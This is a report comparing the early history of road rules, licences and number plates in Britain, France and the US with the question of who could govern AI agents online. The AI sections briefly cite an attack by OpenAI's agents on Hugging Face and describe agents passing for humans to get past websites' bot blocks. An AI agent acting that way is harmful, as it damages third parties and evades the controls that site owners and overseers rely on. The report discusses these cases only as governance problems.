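# Who wrote the rules of the road, and who could write the rules for AI agents online

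## Which rules are in question and what AI agents do online

A motorist at a busy New York junction in 1903 had to settle with strangers which side of the street to keep to, who went first, and who paid if somebody got hurt. The design of the car didn't settle these questions. That year the city's police adopted driving rules drafted by William Phelps Eno, a private citizen who built no cars. An AI agent at an online shop's checkout in 2026 raises similar questions about whether the shop lets it in, whether it discloses that it is software, and who bears the cost if it orders the wrong coat. It is still an open question who should write the rules for such encounters, and the companies that build AI agents are only one candidate.

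In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2024) warned that large numbers of agents would join the economy with "no rules of the road—indeed, no roads". Hadfield pointed out that a person who wants a job has to show identification, and a new company has to register a name, an address and someone who can be sued, but AI agents faced no such requirements.

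### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest grey raincoat in size medium. The agent searches the web, opens the pages of several shops, compares prices, puts a coat in the basket, fills in the delivery form and either pays or stops to ask. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on who is liable for what agents do, describes agents as usually combining a large AI model with "scaffolding", software that connects the model to a web browser and other tools. No programmer has specified the steps in advance, so the agent may take different steps the next time it gets the same request.

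The person who wants the raincoat is the agent's principal, meaning the person or company it acts for. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent, and it corresponds to the carmaker. The parallel is loose, partly because one agent may have several developers. As Interface notes, one firm may train the model while others write the scaffolding and design the interface, which makes it hard to prove whose mistake caused a loss. An AI developer also often runs the agent on its own computers while the principal waits for the result, whereas a carmaker sold the car and the buyer drove it.

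Agents are only one kind of automated visitor to websites. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of the web, lets site owners treat three kinds of AI traffic differently. *New options to manage AI traffic* (Cloudflare, 2026) calls them Search, Training and Agent. Search programs index pages to answer questions about them later, Training programs collect text for building models, and Agent covers automated activity "in real time on a person's behalf". The Agent category is wider than the definition above because it includes a chatbot that fetches a single page to answer a question.

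### How much of the traffic is agents

Bots made 57.5% of web requests in June 2026 and humans made 42.5%, according to the Cloudflare data in HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans*. The 57.5% figure, which is the one most people quote, counts requests rather than people. A request is one call for a page by one browser or program, so one shopper who sends an agent to twenty shops generates at least twenty automated requests.

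Most of those bots are not agents either. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic was now non-human, but non-human traffic also includes search engines, monitoring services and the crawlers that gather training text. In *The Great Divergence*, Weiss (2026) used Cloudflare data for the first quarter of 2026 and put agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks at only 0.16% of traffic from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified. The choice of denominator matters, because in the same quarter bots accounted for more than half of all requests for web pages but only 30.5% of all web traffic.

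The announcement by Cloudflare's chief executive that bots first overtook humans in 2026 is also doubtful. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives Cloudflare's breakdown of page requests for 2025: humans made 43.5%, bots unconnected with AI 47.9%, Google's main crawler 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%. Bots together therefore already made about 56.6% of requests. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that the French security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023, though no single company can see the whole web. The bot majority thus predates AI agents and consists mostly of other bots.

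The rate of growth has changed. The security firm HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, roughly an eightyfold increase from a very small base. By the end of September 2026, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) called agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. All these counts probably miss some agents because, as Osmonbekov explains, detection systems catch only programs that declare themselves or match a known pattern, and an agent using an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Money moves through agents more slowly than page requests do. The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents now handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them, and its analyst Rudy Yang blames unsolved problems of payment and liability, which are as much about rules as about software.

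### Operating rules and product rules

An operating rule governs conduct in a shared space, such as who yields, how fast people may go, and what they must disclose. A product rule governs how cars or AI models are built and tested before anyone uses them. A speed limit is an operating rule, and a requirement that every new car have working brakes is a product rule. For AI agents, a duty to tell a shop that its customer is software would be an operating rule, while a duty on the developer to test a model's hacking ability before release is a product rule.

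Traffic governance dealt with five things, and each has some counterpart online.

| What the rules settled | On the road | For an AI agent online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Who yields, how fast one may drive | How often an agent may load pages, what it must disclose |
| Permission to operate | Driving licences | Whether a shop or payment service admits the agent |
| Identification | Number plates | An agent ID, a credential that ties an agent's actions to a record of who answers for it |
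| Payment for harm | Liability insurance | Who refunds a mistaken order or compensates a company that an agent has hacked |
| Layout and signs | Lanes, kerbs, stop signs | Notices and page formats that tell agents where they may go and what they can do there |

This report examines the claim that most of these operating rules came from outside the carmakers, from police forces, cities, states, highway officials, insurers and motorists' clubs, and that bodies other than AI developers could write such rules for AI agents. The historical half of the claim needs careful testing because different parties may draft, adopt and enforce a rule, and a carmaker that never sat on the committee might still have paid for the draft.

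The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate for software than they were for cars. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest that developers could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human has explicitly approved them. The developer would then be enforcing a rule of conduct through the product itself. A carmaker in 1903 could do little to make drivers keep to the speed limit. So an outside body that writes an operating rule for agents may need the developer's help to make it work, or may find that the developer has already written one.

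### Three problems that such rules solve

Some rules exist only so that everybody does the same thing. For example, when two drivers, A and B, come toward each other on an unmarked road, each can keep to their own right or left. The table lists A's payoff before B's, with 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision or a standstill.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
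| A keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither driver gains by switching alone. If A thinks B will keep right with probability *p*, keeping right is worth *p* to A and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so A should keep right whenever *p* is above one half. A convention therefore nearly enforces itself. Once most drivers expect others to keep right, each has a selfish reason to do the same, which confirms the expectation. The authority mainly has to choose a side and make sure everyone hears about it. It needs constables only for exceptions, such as a driver who cuts a corner because the road looks empty.

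Agents and websites have coordination problems too. If a shop publishes its list of available actions in a format an agent can't read, the agent can't use the list and the shop loses a sale. Some common formats already exist. WebMCP, for example, lets a site offer tools directly to agents, and Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks how many of the larger sites have adopted such standards. Almost anyone both sides listen to, including a developer, can write this kind of rule, because few people have a reason to break it.

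Conflict over space is harder to resolve. A walker and a driver both want the same few yards of street at the same moment, and whoever waits loses time. A rule in favour of walkers makes the driver wait, and the opposite rule makes the walker wait, so the side that has to wait always has a reason to break the rule. When two cars meet, fear of a crash restrains both drivers. But a walker can do little damage to a car, and will usually jump back if the driver pushes through. Somebody therefore has to decide whose claim is better and make the other side comply.

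A website that earns its money from adverts wants a person to see the page, while the agent's principal wants the price and no adverts. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September 2026 the company would block agents by default on pages with adverts, for all domains new to its network. The company takes an advert as a sign that the owner meant a human to land on the page. Site owners can change the setting. An agent that gets past the block loses nothing unless someone catches it, so the rule is only about as effective as the blocking.

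The third problem is harm to people who had no part in the choice. A driver who speeds through a village saves a few minutes, while the villagers bear most of the danger. If the driver gains $2 and the villagers' expected loss is $10, speeding does more harm than good overall, but the driver will still speed. A fine deters the driver only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the gain. If the police catch one speeder in twenty, the fine has to be more than $40, and if nobody can tell whose car it was, no fine of any size will work.

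Agents can put strangers at risk in the same way. Hadfield and colleagues cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but an attacker who hid their tracks, or an agent with no human principal, could leave the victim with nobody to pursue. Even when someone can trace an agent's actions to a person, Hadfield argued, doing so is probably neither cheap nor easy, and rules that cost more to enforce get enforced less often. In the arithmetic above, that lowers the chance of being caught.

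### Four tests for a would-be rule-writer

Since conflict and harm call for enforcement, it makes sense to ask whether a body that might write rules for agents can exclude them and see what they do, which helps indicate whether its rules will hold. It also makes sense to ask whether the body bears the loss and is accountable to those harmed, which helps indicate whose interests the rules will serve.

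A body can exclude agents when it controls a chokepoint, a place or service that users must pass through. A shop can refuse an agent on its own site, but the agent may go to another shop. A company that controls access to a fifth of the web can shut an agent out of far more sites, and a payment network can refuse a purchase wherever the agent tries to make it. A standards committee that controls no chokepoint can only try to persuade others to follow its rules.

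A constable at a junction could see conduct fairly easily, but it is much harder to observe online. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that can identify only the intermediary, not the user behind it. Sixty requests from one address could come from one agent or from sixty customers of the same service. Bot detectors also wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of real traffic in a University of Bamberg study cited by Osmonbekov. A rule-writer who cannot tell an agent from a person will either let offenders through or turn customers away.

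An organization that bears the loss from a harm has a reason to find out how often it happens and what prevents it. An insurer that pays for every broken leg will want to know which drivers cause them. But this reason covers only the losses that the organization itself bears. A website that blocks AI agents protects its advertising income and loses nothing when a shopper then spends an hour comparing prices by hand.

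A rule-writer answers to those harmed if they can make it explain itself and change the rule. A pedestrian knocked down in 1903 could complain to the city or go to court, though both could be slow. A person defrauded by an agent is often not a customer of the network company, insurer or developer whose rules applied, so they can't protest by closing an account. AI developers do better on some of these tests than on others. A developer that runs its own agents can switch them off and can see what they do more closely than any website can, but it bears other people's losses only when courts, contracts or concern for its reputation make it.

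## Police, cities and highway officials write the first driving rules, 1865 to 1935

Drivers kept to one side of the road long before cars existed. In *The Story of Highway Traffic Control*, Eno (1939) recalled that New York's only rule in the 1860s was that a driver who met another vehicle kept to the right. The head of Sydney's traffic police mentioned in a 1903 letter to Eno that drivers in England and Australia kept left. These customs let two drivers pass each other but didn't settle who went first at a crossing or where a cart could stop to unload. When Eno was seven, he and his mother sat in a Broadway jam for at least half an hour, at a time when a dozen vehicles seemed enough to block the street.

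### Parliament and the steam engine

In Britain, Parliament began to regulate powered vehicles decades before the petrol car, because steam engines were already hauling goods and ploughing fields. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, credits the engines' promoters with doing more than anyone to secure the Locomotive Act of 1861, which gave road engines legal recognition and cut their tolls to the level horse-drawn traffic paid. The Act set speed limits of 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. It also let the Home Secretary restrict engines in any district where local people complained of danger.

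Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never used this power to ban engines outright. He generally confined them to the hours between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates. Farmers who ploughed by steam had to move their engines from farm to farm, and could hardly do so in the dark. Hansard also records that Lord Kinnaird, whose two machines served farms five miles apart, told the Lords that a night-only rule would force him to give up the machines.

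The Locomotives Act of 1865 replaced this system. It required a crew of three for each engine and set speed limits of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Mental Floss's *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the best-known clause, which required one crew member to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag and warn anyone with a horse.

The parliamentary record suggests that the Act came from people who wanted to use locomotives, rather than from lobbying by carriage operators and railways, the popular explanation repeated by The Independent. John Agnew, who has studied the newspapers and government papers of the time, traces the law to a campaign against the daytime bans. According to Hansard, the three MPs who introduced the Bill described its object as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes", and its fiercest critics thought it too lenient.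 One of them, Mr Greenwood, tried to kill it at the last stage because narrow country roads were unfit for such engines. Railways and coach owners may have pressed for the strict conditions, but the Bill's sponsors wanted more engines on the road by day. Farmers had more use for an engine that could travel at 4 miles an hour by day than for one that could travel at 10 by night.

MPs argued over the walker. The sponsors added the words "on foot" so that the lookout could not ride, and one member predicted that without a fixed duty to go in front, the man would spend his time chatting to the driver. Another wanted a gap of 100 yards, but opponents replied that the driver would lose sight of anyone that far off. The Commons voted to change "not less" than sixty yards to "not more". In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that a man five yards ahead would then satisfy the law, and the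 final Act went back to "not less". Grey also added a clause preserving the right to sue for injuries, so an owner who obeyed the rules could still have to pay damages for carelessness.

Parliament wrote the rules and gave them legal force, and magistrates fined offenders. Local councils gained power over the hours of travel, and some soon used it. Agnew lists new orders in Dover, Cambridge, London and elsewhere, including one that allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning. The engine builder Thomas Aveling published a 32-page guide explaining the rules to owners and drivers.

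Hansard records that in 1877 an MP called the flag a useless precaution and cited evidence that it frightened horses. In 1878 Parliament cut the walker's distance in England to twenty yards and dropped the flag requirement, although an 1896 Act usually gets the credit for dropping the flag. That Act, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, exempted vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions if they gave off no smoke or visible vapour in normal use. Their speed limit rose to 14 miles an hour. Sir David Salomons, an early motorist, had campaigned for the change, as had businessmen who wanted to sell cars. Heavy engines stayed under the 1865 limits, and Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* was still explaining those limits to employers in 1916.

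The people who wanted to sell or use powered vehicles therefore influenced all three of the main British Acts. They did not get everything they asked for, and Parliament and local councils kept control. Still, their influence makes these Acts weak evidence that outsiders wrote the rules alone, and New York provides stronger evidence.

### A horseman drafts New York's rules

William Phelps Eno had no stake in carmaking. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a research body that grew out of his foundation, he was a devoted horseman who received millions of dollars from his father's property business and never learned to drive. In *Street Traffic Regulation*, Eno (1909) writes that he took up the subject partly because it was hard to get a carriage at the opera. A horse magazine, *The Rider and Driver*, published the first of his articles in January 1900, and *The Wheel*, the paper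 of a national cyclists' league, joined his campaign. He then sent a pamphlet to the city's police stations and firehouses with a slip to sign, and almost all the men signed.

Their superiors took longer to persuade. In 1902 the police commissioner refused to meet Eno, saying that the department enforced laws and did not write them. In February 1903 Eno had an ordinance introduced in the Board of Aldermen, the city's lawmaking body, but one alderman was promoting a rival version that Eno thought was largely copied from his own. Eno then reread the city charter and found that section 315 already made it the duty of the police "to regulate the movement of teams and vehicles" in the streets, so they might not need the aldermen to pass an ordinance.

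Eno took this argument to a new commissioner, Francis Greene, who had believed he lacked the power to sign the "Rules for Driving". Greene signed them on 30 October 1903. The department had no money for printing, so Eno paid for the first copies. The 1909 book gives their number as 70,000, and the 1939 book gives it as 100,000.

New York adopted the rules in 1903, then neglected them for about four years. The 1939 book reproduces the original folder, with Greene's name and the date October 1903. On 14 December 1903 the aldermen passed an ordinance proposed by one of their own members, after Eno and the police had secured some changes. Its fines of $1 to $10 made it useful for punishing offenders, but Eno considered it too complicated to teach anybody how to drive. In 1904 the next commissioner stopped issuing the folder, and Eno did not get the rules back into force until March 1908. Commissioner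 Theodore Bingham issued a revised version on 8 February 1909. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Rules of the Road* (2015) dates the city's adoption to that year instead of 1903.

The first folder had five short articles, and the 1909 edition had eleven. Both required drivers to pass on the right when they met and to overtake on the left. A driver turning right had to stay close to the kerb, while one turning left had to go round the centre of the crossing instead of cutting the corner. Vehicles had to stop with their right side to the kerb, and Eno believed no earlier code contained this rule. Before stopping, a driver had to signal to those behind by raising a whip or hand. North–south traffic had priority over east–west traffic because Manhattan is long and narrow, and Eno advised other cities to leave that rule out.

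Eno borrowed some of his rules from existing state and city laws and from Sydney's traffic regulations, which were a revision of London's. Captain Alexander Piper, the deputy commissioner in charge of traffic, had studied London's streets in 1902 and brought back the "block system", in which the police stop one street so that the crossing street can move. By 1909 one blast of a policeman's whistle stopped north–south traffic and two blasts stopped east–west traffic.

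The folder also favored drivers over walkers. The 1909 edition described roadways as "primarily intended for vehicles", although pedestrians had a right to cross safely and drivers had to take care not to hit them. It advised walkers to look before stepping off the pavement and to cross at right angles, preferably at a regular crossing. This was only advice, unlike the jaywalking rules that car interests later promoted. Still, a carriage owner had drafted the folder and a police commissioner had approved it, and walkers had no part in either decision.

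Eno thought rules would work only if they were concise, simple and just, if every driver was sure to see a copy, and if the police had the orders, powers and training to enforce them. Eno emphasized teaching most, believing that most bad drivers either didn't know the rules and would gladly follow them, or would follow them once they saw the advantage. Only a small group, Eno thought, would always need punishment. Eno also expected drivers who knew the rules to resent anyone who broke them, and so to do part of the policeman's work.

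Eno's main evidence came from London and Paris. London drivers knew the rules and needed constables mostly at busy crossings, while Paris traffic ran fairly smoothly only when a policeman was there. Eno compared the Paris method to making eight people dance the lancers, a set dance, by putting an instructor behind each one to push. The contrast between the cities rests on his own observation, and he gives other reasons for London's good order, including better-trained police and generations of experience with horses. Still, it fits the logic of coordination, since drivers can follow a convention without being policed only if they know it.

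The rules still had to be enforced once drivers knew them. By the end of 1908 the New York traffic squad had 680 men, some on horses and some on bicycles. Eno supplied a reference card that linked each article of the folder to the charter, penal code or ordinance behind it, so that a magistrate could see at once which law a driver had broken. With the deputy commissioner's help, he also designed a card for recording arrests and complaints, which let the police recognise repeat offenders. Eno wanted officers to take a name and send a summons, since an arrest took the officer off the street and could make the driver lose a day's work, but their legal power to do so was doubtful.

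*New York Holds Creepers to Curb*, an article by Fowler in a Utah newspaper, offers some evidence of compliance. It reported that New York's police kept slow vehicles near the kerb better than other cities did. The arrangement was weak because so much depended on one official. Greene's signature had bypassed a slow and quarrelsome elected board, and his successor undid much of the work without needing to ask the board either.

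### Lines, lights and road signs

In October 1903, along with the folder, Eno arranged for a hundred blue and white enamel signs on Fifth Avenue and Broadway that directed slow vehicles to the right-hand kerb. The police had no authority over signs, so Eno went to Jacob Cantor, the borough president of Manhattan, who approved them. Eno found the signs too small, badly hung and often in the way. Over the next three decades other officials took up the same work, and whoever ran the road usually had authority over each new device.

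| Device or standard | Author | Source of authority | Enforcer | Motor clubs and suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre line, Wayne County, Michigan, 1911 | Edward Hines, a member of the county road board | The county board | Local police | Hines had led cyclists' clubs |
| Electric signal, Cleveland, 1914 | James Hoge, an inventor | The city | A policeman, who worked the lights from a booth | The American Traffic Signal Company supplied it |
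| Sign shapes, 1923 | Highway officials of the Mississippi Valley states | Each state highway department | State and local police | Official signs displaced many that motor clubs had put up |
| Rural sign manual, 1927 | American Association of State Highway Officials | Each state highway department | State and local police | Manufacturers made signs to its specifications |
| Urban manual, 1930 | National Conference on Street and Highway Safety | Each city or state that adopted it | City police | Carmakers and motor clubs helped sponsor the conference |
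| National manual, 1935 | A joint committee of the two bodies above | Each state or city that adopted it | State and local police | Through the conference |

A centre line costs little and helps even without a constable there, because it shows both drivers where their half of the road ends. The county board that painted the Michigan line had some connection to the car business. Henry Ford had been one of its first members in 1906, though Hines usually gets the credit for the line.

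Traffic signals developed more slowly. In 1868 John Peake Knight, a railway engineer, put up a gas-lit semaphore outside the Houses of Parliament for a constable to operate. It exploded within weeks, and London had no traffic signals for decades afterward. Eno suggested in 1909 that semaphores with lamps might replace whistles at New York's main crossings and require fewer men. Policemen built some of the early electric signals. Lester Wire of Salt Lake City made one in 1912, and William Potts of Detroit added amber as a third colour to a four-way signal in 1920.

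Cities did not always give traffic light colours the same meaning. On Fifth Avenue in 1920, a green light meant that traffic on the avenue had to stop while the cross streets moved, so a visitor who had learned to go on green could drive into the cross traffic. Rules that worked for local drivers became dangerous once people drove from one city to another.

Road signs varied too. Motor clubs had put up many of the early signs to help their members find their way, and rival clubs sometimes marked the same road differently. In 1922 three state highway officials, W. F. Rosenwald of Minnesota, J. T. Donaghey of Wisconsin and A. H. Hinkle of Indiana, toured several states looking for a common scheme. The Mississippi Valley Association of State Highway Departments agreed on one in 1923.

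The scheme used shape to show how much danger lay ahead. In general, more sides meant more danger, and the officials treated a circle as having infinitely many. A circle meant a railway crossing, an octagon meant stop, a diamond warned of a particular hazard such as a sharp curve, and a square called for more general care. Rectangles carried directions and regulations. Drivers could recognise an outline at dusk, or from too far away to read the words. Keeping circles and octagons for the signs that states would need least often also saved metal, because cutting those shapes from a square sheet wastes the corners.

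The national association of state highway officials took up the scheme and in 1924 chose black letters on yellow for warning signs, because yellow showed up better at night. Stop signs were yellow too, even though red already meant stop on the railways, because no red finish of the time lasted well outdoors.

Federal road money helped the scheme spread, at first indirectly. The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916 offered grants only to states with a highway department, so states without one had to create one. As a result, every state had officials who dealt with the same federal bureau and met their counterparts from other states. A second Act in 1921 concentrated the money on a connected network of main roads, which brought more drivers across state lines. In 1925 the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department handled the grants, appointed a board of state and federal highway officials to choose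 route numbers and common signs. Most of its members came from the states and took the proposals back to their departments.

Carmakers took part in this work but did not control it. The American Association of State Highway Officials' *Proposed Uniform Vehicle Law* (1920) came from a committee of state officials, carmakers and the American Automobile Association. The sign shapes, however, came from officials who had roads to mark and a budget to do it.

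The state officials' manual of 1927 covered signs on rural highways. Cities also had to deal with signals, pedestrian crossings and parking. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which also sponsored the Uniform Vehicle Code, published a separate manual for them in 1930. The standard could then change when a driver went from a country road into a town. The state officials and the National Conference formed a joint committee, and its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* of 1935 covered signs, markings and signals for both rural highways and cities.

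The new manual was only a recommendation, so cities could keep their old signs. In 1944, Congress required signs, markings and signals on new federally funded road projects to have the approval of the state highway department and the agreement of the federal roads agency. The federal government could withhold money from a road if it rejected the signs, but it still had no authority over streets that cities paid for themselves.

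## Number plates and driving licences, 1893 to 1959

If a driver ignores a stop sign, hits somebody and speeds off, a number plate lets the victim, a witness or a constable trace the car to its owner. Drivers must also hold a licence, which a court or an official can take away. Anyone in the street can read a plate, but a policeman usually has to stop a driver to learn whether he has a licence.

Number plates make it easier to fine offenders. Most early car owners were rich, and suspending a licence penalises even drivers who can easily afford a fine.

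### Paris puts names on cars

The Paris police wanted plates on vehicles before there were cars. In 1749 an officer proposed a vehicle register to Louis XV, mainly to keep track of criminals, according to Transportation History's *1893* (2019). Nothing came of it until 1783, when Louis XVI ordered the city's coachmen to fix plates with their names and addresses to their carriages. The Paris Police Ordinance of 14 August 1893 extended the idea to motor vehicles. Each had to carry a metal plate on its left side showing a number and the owner's name and address, and the plate was "never" to be hidden. MoneyWeek's *14 August 1893* credits the rule to Louis Lépine, the city's new police chief, and says the ordinance also created the world's first driving licences.

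An address on a small plate is hard to read on a moving car. In 1898 the prefect told his men to report anyone who drove faster than 12 kilometres an hour inside the Paris fortifications. They answered that they were powerless to stop most of the cars, according to *Motor Cars in Paris*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper. The plate collectors' site Francoplaque shows that from 1901 French plates used district letters instead of the owner's name and address. A short code is easier to remember than an address, but it identifies a person only if somebody keeps a register linking the two.

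### Britain licenses drivers without testing them

British motorists asked for number plates themselves. Hansard records that by October 1902 the Automobile Club was promoting a Bill to put a conspicuous number on every car and to license drivers, while the Chief Constable of Surrey and others were complaining about speeding. In return, the motorists hoped to end the fixed speed limit. The MP who had introduced a Bill for them told the Commons in June 1903 that he had no objection to identification, but that a limit of 12 miles an hour in town and country alike was "ridiculous". Hansard also records that another MP, John Ellis, had suggested much the same exchange a month earlier. The exchange had some logic, because police who could trace a dangerous driver had less need to hold every driver to the same low speed.

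The motorists got only part of what they wanted. Public feeling against cars was strong, and in August the government agreed to keep a speed limit. It also agreed to test drivers before licensing them, according to the Hastings Standard's *Motor Cars* (1903), but the final Act's licensing clauses contain no test.

Under the UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903*, county councils registered each car for a pound and gave it a number. A council had to grant a driving licence to any resident aged 17 or over who paid five shillings, unless a court had disqualified them, so applicants did not have to show they could drive. The licence mattered more after a conviction, when the court had to record the offence on it and could suspend it, though not for a first or second offence of only breaking the speed limit. Because the owner might not have been driving, the Act also made it an offence for an owner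 to withhold information that could identify a reckless driver. After an accident, the driver had to stop and, if asked, give their own name and address and the owner's.

Britain had no compulsory driving test for another three decades. In 1933 over 7,000 people died on its roads and over 216,000 were injured, according to figures given to the Lords the following year and recorded in Hansard. In 1934 Oliver Stanley, the Minister of Transport, introduced a Bill that included a driving test, which the motoring organisations fought hard. They still had some chance to shape it, because Stanley's successor, Leslie Hore-Belisha, sent the draft test rules to a large number of representative organisations. He told the Commons he had received many helpful suggestions.

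The driving test cost 7s 6d. Candidates had to show that they understood the Highway Code and could reverse, turn in three points, start on a hill and stop in an emergency, according to Country Life. The test became compulsory on 1 June 1935, but only for people who had applied for a licence on or after 1 April 1934, so earlier drivers never had to take it. Examiners failed about 7% of candidates in March 1935 and about 37% by late 1939.

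### American states start with paid drivers

Plates spread quickly in the United States. In 1901 New York made owners register their cars and display their initials on the back. Massachusetts began issuing official plates in 1903, and nearly all the other states had followed by 1918.

But a plate identified only the car. In *Right or Privilege?*, a history of California's driving licences, Pinski (2022) found many newspaper stories in which the police had traced the owner but couldn't tell who had been driving, especially if the car was borrowed, stolen or second-hand. In one month of 1912, Los Angeles had over thirty crashes after which no driver came forward. A register of AI agents would leave a similar gap if it named an agent's owner but not the person who gave the instruction.

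California passed its first licence law in 1905 at the request of the state's Automobile Club. It required owners to register their cars, and paid drivers, called chauffeurs, to register their names, pay $2 and wear a badge. The Secretary of State, Charles Curry, then decided that owners who drove themselves, and any relatives who drove, were chauffeurs too. Motor clubs supported licensing the men they hired but were furious that their own members would need licences. They sent representatives to the state capital, and Curry took legal advice and backed down.

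Cities had banned steam cars outright, and Pinski suggests that early motorists supported licences because they preferred rules they could accept to a ban on their own vehicles. Pinski also suggests that suspending the licences of a few reckless drivers let the clubs blame those drivers, rather than cars in general, for the danger.

Some people wanted licences to keep out competitors. In 1902 the carriage drivers of Pasadena proposed an annual fee of $50. Older members hoped it would shut out men who worked only in the busy season. In 1917 the Automobile Club of Southern California backed permits for jitneys, private cars that picked up passengers for a small fare, because the jitneys crowded the business district. Safety was part of the argument, but streetcar and taxi companies also stood to gain.

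New York also licensed paid drivers first. Its 1910 law, sponsored by the assemblyman Albert Callan, required chauffeurs to pass an examination to get a paper licence with a photograph, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Driver's License Used to Say Who Can Drive*. On one day that July, about 15% of the 500 chauffeurs who took the examination failed, and many could barely read the questions. People who drove their own cars didn't need a licence until 1917 in New York City and 1924 in the rest of the state.

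Maryland licensed and examined drivers from 1910 and created a commissioner to take over the records of cars and chauffeurs. The Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1910 Session* (1910) show that a licence holder had to swear he had personally driven at least 2,000 miles.

### How long the states waited to test drivers

Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first state licence laws in 1903, and neither required a test, as Nix (2016) notes in *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), gives both years for every state.

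| State | First licence law | First examination | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | 1903 | 1920 | 17 |
| Missouri | 1903 | 1952 | 49 |
| New Jersey | 1906 | 1913 | 7 |
| Rhode Island | 1908 | 1908 | 0 |
| Maryland | 1910 | 1910 | 0 |
| California | 1913 | 1927 | 14 |
| New York | 1924 | 1924 | 0 |
| Wisconsin | 1929 | 1956 | 27 |
| South Dakota | 1954 | 1959 | 5 |

The median gap between requiring a licence and requiring an examination was five and a half years across all 50 states. Sixteen states introduced an examination in the same year as the licence or the year after, while nineteen took more than ten years. States that required licences early were generally slower to add an examination. The median gap was 12 years among the 15 that required a licence by 1920, counting Hawaii, then a territory. It was only two and a half years among the 28 that began in 1930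 or later, probably because they could copy a complete system from their neighbours. South Dakota was the last state to require a licence, in 1954, and the last to require an examination, in 1959.

The table mostly dates laws for ordinary drivers and puts earlier chauffeur laws in footnotes. Massachusetts, for instance, had examined chauffeurs since 1907. Some of the table's dates are also doubtful. It shows Nebraska and New Mexico licensing drivers by 1929, but the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Motor Vehicle Operators' and Chauffeurs' License Act* (1930), a model law within the Uniform Vehicle Code, lists both among the states that licensed nobody. The same list dates Maine's licensing of all drivers seven years earlier than the table does. Pinski dates California's first competency tests to 1925 rather than 1927. Errors of this size would move the median a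 little but wouldn't remove the long delays in states such as Missouri and Wisconsin.

A law could also have little effect. California's 1913 Act required every driver to have a licence, but in 1917 a newspaper described this requirement as "almost a dead letter". The state began to apply it seriously only that year.

One reason for the delay is that a state could identify drivers without testing them. A clerk could file names and addresses, but testing required examiners in every district. To save money, the 1930 model law let the state appoint sheriffs, police chiefs and town marshals as examiners. In states that were licensing drivers for the first time, it also let officials excuse from the test anyone who applied within three months and had driven satisfactorily for a year. The conference explained in its notes that testing these people would cause "much resentment" and a great deal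 of expense. Existing drivers could therefore avoid the test, as they did in Britain.

### Whether licences and tests prevented crashes

The conference had no doubt that examinations reduced accidents. In its notes on the model law, it pointed out that about eleven states had required examinations for several years, and that practically all of them had better accident records than the average for all states. As possible reasons, it suggested that examinations kept out a few people who failed repeatedly and made others study before they tried again, and that some bad drivers probably never applied.

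These mechanisms are plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for them. Most of the states that examined drivers were in the north-east, and the comparison does not adjust for differences in roads, policing or the distances people drove. The conference was also trying to persuade other states to pass the law.

The British figures have a similar problem. Deaths fell by 1,000, from just over 7,000, within a year of the test's introduction, according to The Press and Journal's *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* (2015). But Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test* notes that the test arrived with a 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns and new pedestrian crossings. Since only new drivers took the test, it could hardly have caused most of such a sudden fall.

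Evidence was still thin decades later. *Identification of Driver Licensing Research Requirements* (Gilbert, Waller and Li, 1980), a review for the US road safety agency, concluded that licensing had developed largely to identify drivers and set some minimal requirements, with little thought about how its parts worked together to make people drive safely. Only one of the research topics it ranked as most urgent promised an immediate reduction in injuries. That topic was requiring young beginners to wear seat belts as a condition of their licence.

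Some modern evidence suggests that licences help with identification. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula, in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*, studied fatal crashes in US states that began to license undocumented migrants. The total death rate didn't change significantly, but hit-and-run crashes made up a smaller share of the deaths. Licensed migrants may have been more willing to stay at the scene because they were more likely to have insurance. This is weak evidence about drivers in 1910, but it fits the states' original reason for wanting licences.

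### States accept one another's licences

A driver with a valid plate and licence at home could still be stopped in another state. In October 1910, a writer in a New Jersey border town complained that New York cars drove through almost daily with only a New York tag, while New York could stop New Jersey cars that had no New York tag. The complaint, reprinted in the Mahwah Museum's *This Day in History* (1910), included a request that New Jersey do the same to New York cars.

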